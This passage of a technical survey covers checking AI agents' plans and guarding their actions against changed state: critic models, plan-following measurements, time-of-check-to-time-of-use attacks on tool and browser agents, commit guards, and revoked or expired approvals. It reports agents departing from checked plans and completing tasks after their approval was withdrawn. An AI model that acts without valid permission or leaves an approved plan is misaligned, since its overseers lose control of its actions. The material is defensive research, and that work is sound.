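Precision here is the share of approved plans that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that were approved. Precision matters more for an agent about to cancel a ticket. About four in ten of the plans approved using GPT-4o's translations were invalid.

The result is "unknown" when NuSMV can't parse the translation. Ramani and colleagues left these cases out of the first three columns and reported them separately, but an agent still has to decide whether to act in these cases. If we count every "unknown" as incorrect, GPT-5's accuracy falls from 95.9% to about 89%, and GPT-4o's from 52.1% to about 34%.

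More surprisingly, both models did worse when they translated the plan, and GPT-5 took about a third of the time when it judged the plan directly. NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translation, and in some cases GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. The encoding can also let faults through. A valid plan must end with the goal achieved, but $F(\text{goal})$ is true even if a later step undoes the goal. The translation also uses preconditions as conditions on an action's effects, so an impossible action may do nothing while the plan continues.

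Direct judgement may not stay ahead on harder problems, because GPT-5 may have seen similar tasks in training and PlanBench's tasks are fairly small. A person can also inspect and reuse a translation. For an airline with fixed rules, having an expert correct the translated rules once and keeping them seems safer than generating new ones for every plan.

### Asking another model to judge

A critic, a language model that judges a plan, needs no formal rules. It may detect that the glass is upside down even though nobody wrote a rule about glasses. But it can also miss faults and flag steps that are fine.

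VerifyLLM (Grigorev et al.) checks a plan using a sliding window. For each action, the critic is given the task and up to five actions on either side, and chooses whether to keep the action, remove it, move it or insert a missing prerequisite. The program makes the change and moves on to the next action, repeating the whole pass until the plan stops changing. In one example, the critic removes a second "pour tea" from a plan for making tea and adds the missing tea bag.

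A window of five steps had the best F1 score, 0.65, compared with 0.58 for three and 0.54 for seven. The drawback is that a critic with a short window can miss conflicts between distant steps. Suppose a robot fills its hands at step 2 and needs a free hand at step 14. A validator keeps track of the full hands through the whole plan, but step 2 is outside the critic's window when it checks step 14.

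VerifyLLM also translates the task into temporal logic. For making tea, the formula is

$$F(\text{heat water}) \wedge F(\text{add tea}) \wedge F(\text{serve}),$$

which is true whatever order the three things happen in. No model checker tests the plan against it. The critic just receives its terms as hints, and removing the translation made little difference.

Grigorev and colleagues took plans for household tasks by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and measured how closely the corrected versions resembled a reference plan. With Claude as the critic, ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan on average, but missing actions barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. They did not run the plans in a simulator. A plan can work even if it differs from the reference, or resemble it closely and fail at one step, so these figures are weak evidence of how many plans the critic made feasible. It probably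 wasn't many, since the corrected plans were still missing ten actions on average.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to check and revise a plan. One model, the judge, reads the whole sequence of actions and marks any that should be removed or are missing, with a reason for each. The other, the planner, makes the changes, and the judge reads the new version. The loop stops when the judge marks no more changes, or after five rounds.

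The test used 100 recorded episodes, containing 1,408 actions, from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. Human annotators had marked the faulty actions. In the last column of the table, the same model is both judge and planner.

| Judge | One pass: faults found / objections that were right | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% / 93% | 88% / 90% |
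| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% / 90% | 89% / 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% / 85% | 75% / 89% |
| Fixed rules | 22% / 71% | Not tested |

In slides about the work, Hariharan and colleagues state that 96.5% of plans were "fixed" within three rounds. In the paper, they describe this figure as the share of plans that needed no further changes by then. A plan therefore counts as fixed when the loop stops changing it, whether or not it would work. DeepSeek-R1 missed about a third of the faults, so a loop that relies on it can stop with those faults still in the plan.

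The judge's mistakes could also damage a good plan. In one episode, a person setting the table put down a plate and then picked up a second one. The judge marked the second plate as redundant, and a planner that acted on this would leave the table one plate short. (A later section covers the harm from repeated repair by unreliable critics.) Judges also tended to miss problems that spanned many steps, such as an object picked up long before its use.

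This study's purpose was to tidy up recordings, and it is better evidence about that than about feasibility. Many of the faults were merely unnecessary actions, and a plan can succeed despite those. Dantas and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias.

A plan's apparent quality may also be a poor predictor of its success. Oota and colleagues had a language model score plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3, based only on the goal, the tools and the plan. The correlation between a plan's score and its success was never stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans for an ordinary step-by-step agent averaged 2.84 out of 3, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. This may be partly because the agent didn't follow the plans.

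### When the agent leaves the checked plan

A validator's approval of the flight plan is worthless if the agent then skips the booking or books a different flight.

Measurements by Oota and colleagues from September 2026 suggest that such departures are common when an agent merely has its plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if every step the scorer could check happened in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

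| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |

Agents followed their plans more often on a fourth benchmark, WebArena, which also involves websites. The paper gives two inconsistent ranges for it, 42–68% and 66–69%. All these percentages are rough.

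Agents also depart from plans that people write for them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. Its standard instructions contain an unenforced four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

Each run's overall score was the geometric mean of three measures: the share of the plan's phases it included, the share in the right order, and how far it avoided phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for inclusion, 0.5 for order and 1 for avoiding outside phases, which gives $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

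Behavior learned in training seems to explain many of the departures from the plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote a reproduction test anyway. When they moved that phase after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to carry it out before patching. Repeating the plan every five steps helped somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, and all four models fixed more bugs.

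A stronger remedy is to have ordinary software run the plan and call the model only to carry out each step, which guarantees that the steps happen in the checked order. Oota and colleagues tried this with several kinds of plan, the simplest being a fixed list with no replanning. The table compares the fixed list's success rate with that of agents that were only shown a plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4: in view / enforced | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
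|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% / 56% | 54% / 55% | 15% / 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% / 37% | 22% / 30% | 13% / 25% |
| WebArena | 47% / 37% | 34% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Enforcing plans helped Gemma a lot on two benchmarks but lowered DeepSeek-V4's score on WebArena by ten points. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the agents with a plan in view could choose among four kinds of plan. Still, the drop makes sense, because nobody had validated the plans, and an agent that has to stick to a bad plan can't use what it learns along the way.

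More flexible methods did better. Splitting the task into subgoals and assigning each to a separate worker raised DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld to 84%. Trying several plans and keeping the best run raised it to 92%, but that method resets the world between attempts, which an agent can't do after cancelling a real airline ticket.

An agent that uses a validator can change its plan partway through and still have every step checked. The software can allow only the next step of the approved plan. To do something else, the agent can submit a new plan for the remaining steps, which the validator checks from the current state in one more pass.

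## Checking the world again at the moment of action

A plan can pass validation and still fail because the state changes before the agent acts. Suppose the agent sees that one evening seat is left, reasons for two minutes, and then cancels the morning ticket. Those two minutes are the check-to-use gap, the time between reading a fact and acting on it. If the evening seat sells during the gap, the plan fails. Security engineers call this fault TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

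Checking again just before acting shortens the gap between the check and the action. At the rate of sale assumed earlier, cutting that gap from two minutes to one second reduces the chance of losing the last seat from about 6% to about 0.06%. The chance never reaches zero, because checking and cancelling are still separate calls.

To close the gap, the test has to be part of the action. When the agent books the seat, the airline's system sells it only if it is still free, and no other sale can happen between the test and the booking. But the system doesn't check whether the evening seat is free when the agent cancels the old ticket. The airline could add this test by offering a single "exchange" call that cancels the old ticket only if it can book the new seat in the same step. A commit guard is a test like this, built into an action, that blocks the action if a stated condition no longer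 holds.

### How attackers can use the gap

Things can change by chance between an agent's check and its action, but an attacker can also change them on purpose. This kind of attack is much older than AI agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on Unix file systems. A privileged program checks that a file is safe to use and then opens it by name, but in between an attacker makes the name refer to a different file. The program can defend against this by getting a fixed reference to the file and using it from then on, or by using an operation that combines the check and the use. Agents give an attacker more time than ordinary programs do, because the model has to reason between the check and the action.

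In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study this fault in agents built on language models. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They dropped tasks about a different kind of attack and tasks that needed only one tool call, and named the remaining 66 TOCTOU-Bench. In 56 of the 66, they found an early call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed. Nobody attacked the agents, so this is a count of opportunities for attack.

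They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring the calls | GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and lists risky pairs of tools; a program halts any run that uses one | Detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the agent's own |
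| Fusing tools | One call performs both steps of a risky pair | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewording the requests did little, probably because most of them already specified what to do. The monitor missed most faults because it used only the tool descriptions, while the human labellers also considered the request and the plan. Fusing tools had the clearest effect, but it means the model can no longer read the first result before the second step. A fused call also still leaves 0.07 seconds between its two steps, so it closes the gap only if nothing else can change the data in that time. Lilienthal and Hong nevertheless describe the call as atomic, meaning that nothing can happen in the middle of it.

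With all three defences, the share of runs that contained the fault fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, 83% of the total, but it may include only faults that the monitor could detect.

Research on this fault is still young. The July 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on it, this one and the study by Jiang and colleagues.

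### Web pages that change during planning

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents. They built nine pages that changed on a fixed schedule and added five cases from real websites, including eBay and Amazon.

| What changes | Example | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up appears on top of the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | The agent may pay up to $600 for a ticket, and the price rises from $500 to $700 | 10 of 10 |
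| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, so if a pop-up appears over the button while they are planning, they click the pop-up instead. Even an agent that finds the right button can still act on an outdated price if the price beside the button has risen.

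These changes also happen without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and partly covers the area a reader would click.

As a defence, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent was planning. Just before each action, a program checked the record and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times with one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. The fault occurred at least once in every case without the defence and never with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Merely warning the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still chose an action from an old view of the page and carried it out on a new one.

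These results cover only harmful actions. The program may also cancel an action because an unrelated advertisement has refreshed, so an agent that never makes a harmful click may still struggle to finish its task on a page that changes often.

The check also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the program's last look and the click. If planning takes between $a$ and $b$ seconds, with every duration equally likely, a change that an attacker schedules in advance falls inside a gap of $w$ seconds with probability at most

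$$\frac{w}{b-a}.$$

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds in this setup, so the chance of hitting the gap was at most $0.13/5$, or 2.6%. The researchers tried two timing strategies 1,000 times each and succeeded twice with one and three times with the other. The risk to one user is small, but it could matter on a page that thousands of agents visit.

Browsers offer no standard way to test a page and click on it in a single step, because the page's own scripts keep running while the agent acts. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit an action with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and having the browser act only if the condition still holds.

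### How databases close the gap

Databases have long had to deal with multiple programs changing the same records. One solution is for a program to lock a record while it works, so that other programs must wait until the record is unlocked. This works well for programs that take milliseconds, but an agent might hold the lock for minutes while it reasons, or overnight while it waits for a person's approval.

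Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed a method without locks. It has three phases:

1. The program reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. The system checks whether any other program has since changed something that this program read.
3. If not, the copies replace the originals. Otherwise, the program starts again.

Let $R$ be the set of records that the program read, and let $W_1, \dots, W_k$ be the sets of records written by the programs that finished writing after it started. In the simplest version, the program passes the check if

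$$R \cap W_i = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The check is a commit guard because no other program can write during the second and third phases, so nothing can change between the check and the write.

Kung and Robinson called the method optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. If two programs each use one of $n$ equally popular records, they need protection from each other about once in every $n$ runs. This assumption is less safe for agents, because their long first phase gives other programs more time to interfere. In Kung and Robinson's design, the system keeps only a limited number of past writes on record, so a program that takes too long fails the check automatically. If a program keeps failing, they suggest running it once more with all other programs locked out.

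The web has a simpler form of the same idea. In Fielding and Reschke's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (2014), a request can carry a precondition that the server tests before making the change, usually that the document is still the version the client read. This prevents the "lost update" problem, in which two people open the same document and the second to save overwrites the first one's edits.

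*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for agents working on the same code that checks whether an agent's information is still current when it tries to change a file. Every file has a version number, and the agent must declare which version it expects. If any file the agent relied on has changed, STORM rejects the write. The agent then receives the file's current content, the changes since it last read the file, and a list of other files that have changed since it read them. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

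### Which changes should block an action

A new version number shows that something has changed, but the change may not matter. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. While the agent waits for approval, the customer's display name might change, the limit might fall to £90 or £50, or another worker might issue the refund. Each of these events changes a version number, but the £80 refund is wrong only if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already issued the refund.

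Lyu and colleagues call any change of version a version conflict, and call it a decision conflict only if it removes the justification for the action. In their scripted tests, a program that made a new plan after every version conflict discarded all 84,000 actions that were still justified. (These runs repeated just six harmless changes, so the number says nothing about how often such changes occur in practice.)

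Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared commit guards on this problem. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, contains 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. While an action is pending, a second program changes something. The three main guards differ in what they test just before the write:

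- The epoch guard blocks the action if anything has changed since the agent's read, using one counter for the whole system.
- The version guard blocks the action if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- The predicate guard blocks the action only if its safety condition is now false.

For example, an agent may want to promote a snapshot, which makes a saved copy of a dataset the official one. It has read version 17 of the snapshot's record. At that point, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it, and the policy allows promotion. The safety condition requires these three facts and also that the data be intact. The table shows what each guard does after three possible changes:

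| Change before the promotion | New version | Is promotion still safe? | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone adds an audit note to the record | 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| The system logs a note elsewhere | 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The failed validation and the audit note both change the version from 17 to 18, so the version guard can't distinguish them. The predicate guard looks at the validation result itself. In a simplified database command, it might look like this:

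```
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 42
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK';
```

The database tests the conditions and changes the record in one step. If a condition is false, the database finds no matching record and changes nothing. A version guard would use `AND version = 17` in place of the last four lines.

### What happened on a real database

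Zheng and colleagues ran these operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with 3,520 trials for each method. The actions came from a script, so the results don't depend on any model's ability. They timed each change to fall in the gap between the method's check and its action, if it had one.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that caused a needless block | Safe completion, share of all trials |
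|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check beforehand | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The design of the test explains most of these numbers. In 1,600 of the 3,520 trials, or 45.5%, the change made the action unsafe. With no guard, every one of those actions went through. The separate check did no better because each change came just after it. Another 1,600 trials contained a harmless change, and in four fifths of these it altered the record's version. The 80% therefore reflects the researchers' choice of changes. (A later section considers what needless blocks cost.)

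Safe completion also counts trials in which the other program had already produced the right result, for example by restarting a job before the agent did. The predicate guard therefore scored above 54.5%, the share of trials in which the action itself was safe.

A second test measured how well a separate check works when changes are timed at random. Up to 16 programs changed records while the agents paused to "think" for a fraction of a second. With 16 programs and mostly harmful changes, writes without a check were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. With a separate check, the unsafe rate was at most 0.2% in every version of the test. A separate check therefore protects well against randomly timed changes, but it can fail every time against someone who can make a change between the check and the write.

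Commit guards add almost no time. A typical write took 0.19 milliseconds with the predicate guard and 0.10 with the version guard. PostgreSQL's strictest setting, which detects conflicts between programs and makes the agent's write start again, prevented unsafe writes just as well but took 0.68 milliseconds.

### What the guards can miss

A predicate guard tests only the conditions that someone has written into it. Zheng and colleagues prepared five hazards that the conditions didn't mention:

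| Hazard | Predicate guard | Version and epoch guards |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for granting a role expires | Allows | Block |
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same dataset | Allows | Block |
| Someone else starts replacing the same password or key | Allows | Block |
| A new job starts to use a file that the agent is about to delete | Allows | Allow |
| Other work uses up the computing quota that the agent needs | Allows | Allow |

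The predicate guard let all five hazards through in every trial. The version and epoch guards caught the three that changed the agent's own record. These cruder guards have the advantage that they can stop a danger nobody anticipated. They missed the other two hazards because those changed different tables, which neither the record's version number nor the system-wide counter covered.

Adding the missing condition doesn't always solve the problem. In the example of the file that a new job starts to use, the researchers added a test for references from other jobs to the deletion command. The test worked when the reference was already in the database. But when another program was still saving the reference as the deletion began, the deletion went through in all 100 trials, because the test read the database as it was before the save. The gap closed only when both programs had to lock the file's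 record before doing anything. A guard like this works only if every program that can change the facts it tests follows the same locking rule.

Even a correctly designed version guard can fail if the model supplies the version number. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but mistakenly writes 18 in its request. If the snapshot then fails validation, its record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the guard allows the failed snapshot to be promoted. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 3,456 actions proposed by three models, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. Almost all came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, that model gave a different version from the one it had seen. When the software kept its own record of the version the agent had read, no unsafe writes got through.

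The models' stated confidence also did not work as a guard. It scored between 0.40 and 0.57 at separating safe actions from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most proposals came with very high confidence, yet without a guard about four in ten were unsafe. This is expected, because there is no sign of the change in the model's history.

The models in this study were small. The main ones had about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 31 billion. The larger models' confidence was no more informative than the smaller models'. Bigger models may copy version numbers more reliably, but the software can record the number instead.

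After a guard blocks an action, the agent may simply try again. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues used only cases in which trying again would be unsafe, and varied what they told the model:

| Information after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition has failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
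| Which precondition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard would have blocked a bad retry too. But a clear explanation prevents such wasted attempts, and it is easy to provide because the guard already has the information.

None of these guards can detect that the user now wants something else, so they can't catch a plan based on an outdated requirement.

### Approvals that someone has withdrawn

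An agent can lose permission to act while everything else stays the same. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent approved to deploy some software. The approver withdraws permission, but the software and its destination haven't changed, so a version guard on the software passes and the agent deploys it.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults of this general kind in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one of these, in an agent program called OpenClaw. The approval covered a command that ran a script, but the script's contents could change before it ran. The developers fixed this by tying the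 approval to a copy of the file and refusing to run the script if it no longer matched. (Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the fault is in other products.)

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether newer, more capable models notice such changes when acting as agents. Each agent worked on tasks such as updating a support ticket and was told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approver withdrew the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without valid permission.

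| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Could ask for the current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

(The counts for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that its provider's safety filter refused.)

The first column is partly unfair to the agents, because in 22 of the 36 runs they couldn't have detected the change with their tools. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission eight times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 nine times. The last column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs and nearly always stopped, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in 12. The strongest models almost always respected a change when they had information about it, but some often didn't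 check for one.

A commit guard works even if the agent doesn't check for changes itself. In another test, three agents fixed bugs in a real software package and then tried to publish their work after losing approval to do so. All 12 attempts succeeded when nothing checked the approval. When the approval was checked, none of the 12 succeeded, and in 11 of those runs the agent published to a test site instead, which its instructions allowed.

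The guard has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a support ticket and approval B covers version 8. The ticket moves to version 8, and the approver withdraws approval B. If the guard checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval covers version 8, A passes the first check and B passes the second, although no live approval covers version 8.

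When one service holds the approval and another makes the change, neither can check the approval and make the change in a single step. In ShiftGuard's tests, when the agent's permission came from a separate service and the researchers withdrew it just after the check, 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation that works once, for one exact action. The other service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change. The reservation still works until it expires, even if the approver changes their mind, so this method limits how long an outdated approval can be used but doesn't prevent its use.

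### Approvals that expire before use

An approval can also become wrong without anyone withdrawing it. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied systems that adjust themselves continuously, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings to limit interference. A controller proposes an action, and a language model approves or rejects it. The approval may be correct for the state the model was given, but the system keeps changing while the model decides. If the model takes two seconds and the system updates every quarter of a second, the approval arrives eight updates late.

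To measure the effect of the delay alone, the researchers replaced the language model with a fixed rule that was always right at the time of the check. They then applied the same rule to the same action eight steps later. Across five simulators, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had become wrong.

Their remedy is to estimate how long each approval will last. Let $m$ be the distance between the current value of some measurement and its safety limit, and let $v$ be the average size of its recent changes per step. The estimated lifetime in steps is

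$$\delta = \min\left(\delta_{\max}, \frac{m}{\max(v, \varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is a fixed upper limit and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. It currently loses 6%, and this figure has been changing by about one percentage point per step. The approval should then last about four steps, so the system rejects it if it arrives after eight and does something safer instead.

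This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. The estimate is based on recent changes, so a sudden jump can still make it wrong. A low rate doesn't show that the method works well, since a system could reach 0% by rejecting nearly everything. Shraga and colleagues checked network performance in only one simulator, where it was as good with the method as without it, but worse with a fixed time limit for all approvals.

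Shraga and colleagues also tested four real language models as approvers in the sensor network. Eight steps after approval, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable. These figures include actions that the models should never have approved. The researchers have not yet tested their method on approvals from a language model.

They recommend that every approval record the action and the state that the approver checked, the time of the check, when the approval expires or needs a new check, and what to do if it has expired. Doing nothing after an approval expires isn't always safe. The traveller can safely wait for a new approval while they still hold the morning ticket, but once the agent has cancelled it, someone else may buy the last evening seat while they wait.

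## Checking that a stored plan still rests on current facts

A version guard can miss an outdated plan when one agent makes the plan and another carries it out. If the second agent reads the records just before acting, the guard checks the versions that agent read and finds nothing out of date. The plan may still depend on older versions that only the first agent read.

Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, illustrate this with a shipping example. A planner reads version 3 of a requirement, writes a plan to ship an order, and stores the plan in shared memory. A cancellation then creates version 4 of the requirement, but nobody replaces the plan. Another agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan, and ships the cancelled order.

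### Current facts and current plans

The shipping agent has the current version of the requirement, but the planner used an older one. Chen and colleagues use "observation currency" for whether the acting agent has the current version of each relevant fact, and "derivation currency" for whether the planner used that same version.

For a fact $x$, let $F(x)$ be the version the planner used, $C(x)$ the version the acting agent holds, and $H(x)$ the current version. Observation currency means that $C(x) = H(x)$ for every relevant fact, and derivation currency means that $F(x) = H(x)$. An action can have either one without the other:

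| Situation | $F$ | $C$ | $H$ | Observation-current? | Derivation-current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old plan and a fresh copy of the requirement | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| A new plan and an old copy of the requirement | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| A new plan and a fresh copy | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

### How PlanFence works

Chen and colleagues built a program called PlanFence that checks both. Each shared fact has one owner, the only agent allowed to change it. A change creates a new record with its own identifier and leaves the old record as it was. The process has five steps:

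1. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches links to the exact records it gave the model for planning.
2. When another agent is ready to act, PlanFence follows these links back to the facts that the application has declared relevant to the action. This gives $F$.
3. It asks the owner of each of these facts for the current version, $H$.
4. If $F$, $C$ and $H$ agree for every declared fact, PlanFence releases the action.
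5. If they don't, it fetches any newer records the agent lacks and asks for a new plan, which goes through the same check. If that plan fails too, PlanFence blocks the action.

In the shipping case, $F$ is 3 while $C$ and $H$ are both 4. The agent already has the new requirement, so PlanFence requests a new plan without fetching anything.

The links may pass through other records. If the planner worked from a review of the requirement, PlanFence follows the links from the plan to the review and then to version 3. It stops at the first declared fact on each path, because version 4 may link to version 3 as part of its history. If one path leads to version 3 and another to version 4, the plan mixes old and new information, and PlanFence blocks the action. It also blocks the action if a record is missing or an owner doesn't respond.

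### What the check guarantees

If an action passes, each declared input covered by the plan's links matched the version that the input's owner reported during the check. Refreshing the agent's memory can't make an old plan pass, because $F$ depends only on links that never change. For example, installing version 4 changes $C$, but the plan still links to version 3.

The owners may answer at slightly different moments, and a fact can still change between the last answer and the action.

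The guarantee also requires the application to attach every link correctly, declare every relevant fact, and keep old records for as long as someone might use a plan based on them. The owners have to answer honestly too. Attaching links is fairly easy, because the application only needs to log what it put in the model's context and doesn't need the model to identify what it used. Declaring the right facts is harder. PlanFence won't detect changes to a fact the application omits, and it blocks the action if the application declares a fact to which the plan has no link.

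Current inputs don't make a plan correct, either. In a control test in which nothing changed, two of 30 recorded decisions were simply wrong.

### What the experiments found

An existing validator can detect an outdated plan if it has the right evidence. S-Bus, which Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, describes, applies the optimistic method of Kung and Robinson to agents. Its server logs the records each agent requests, and it rejects the agent's work if any of them has since changed. Chen and colleagues replayed 30 recorded decisions with a changed requirement and counted how often each method detected the change:

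| Method | Planning and action in one session | Another agent inherits the plan |
|---|---|---|
| S-Bus with its own log | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| S-Bus with the versions the planner used | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| PlanFence | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

PlanFence's two misses were trials that timed out while starting. After the handoff, the log contained only the acting agent's reading of the new requirement, so S-Bus found no conflict. Once the researchers supplied the planner's versions, S-Bus detected every conflict. PlanFence has the advantage of getting these versions from the plan's own links, so nobody has to pass them on separately or keep all the facts in one shared service.

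The researchers also ran live workflows with five agents, all using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on tasks involving reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. In each of 30 tasks, a requirement changed after planning. The table includes a control, run later, in which the acting agent received the new requirement before choosing its action.

| Method | Correct main action | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
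| Refresh the facts after the agent chooses an action | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refresh the facts before the agent chooses an action | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Check the plan's links through a shared store | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| PlanFence | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The zero in the top row shows little about the model's judgement, because the new requirement arrived after the agent had made its choice. When the agent saw the requirement before choosing, it nearly always adapted, but those tasks still failed because another agent, the auditor, was still using the old requirement and undid the correct action. PlanFence gives the auditor the checked facts, which accounts for part of its success. However, its auditors repeated a valid action 10 times, compared with four with the shared store, and a repeated shipment could be costly.

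Agents don't always adapt when they have the new facts. In 30 earlier runs without any check, 25 agents had the revised requirement alongside a plan based on the old one. Fifteen acted wrongly and ten acted correctly. (Chen and colleagues chose this measure after seeing the runs, so they treat it as motivation for the later tests.)

Allowing only one new plan is a serious limit when facts change quickly. In the simulation, replanning took two seconds while the requirement kept changing at random. The expected column uses the earlier formula for the chance that a fact stays the same, $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, with $\tau = 2$ seconds.

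| Changes per second, $\lambda$ | Expected to pass, of 30 | Completed with PlanFence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The simple formula fits well. When only an unrelated fact changed twice a second, all 30 actions went through. Some of the blocks were probably unnecessary, because the requirement alternated between two states. After two changes it would be back in the state the new plan was based on, but with a different version number.

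### When asking costs less than announcing

Instead of asking for current versions before each action, agents could announce every change to each other. Chen and colleagues compare the traffic from the two methods. Let $\rho$ be the average number of changes per checked action, $N$ the number of agents, and $c$ the size of one announcement to one agent. Announcing changes then uses

$$W_{\text{announce}} = \rho(N-1)c$$

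bytes per action. For checking, let $d$ be the number of relevant facts, $q$ the combined size of a query and its answer, and $\nu$ the number of times the full check runs. The traffic is

$$W_{\text{check}} = \nu dq.$$

Checking uses less traffic when $W_{\text{check}} < W_{\text{announce}}$, which means that $\rho$ is above

$$\rho^* = \frac{\nu dq}{(N-1)c}.$$

Suppose there are five agents and one relevant fact, an announcement takes 1 KiB (1,024 bytes), and a query with its answer takes 2 KiB. If the plan has changed, the check runs twice, so

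$$\rho^* = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 2}{4 \times 1} = 1.$$

With four changes per action, announcing would use 16 KiB and checking 4 KiB. With one change every four actions, announcing would use 1 KiB and checking would still use 4 KiB, or 2 KiB for a plan that passes the first time. Adding agents lowers the rate of change above which checking uses less data, because each announcement goes to more recipients. Adding relevant facts raises it.

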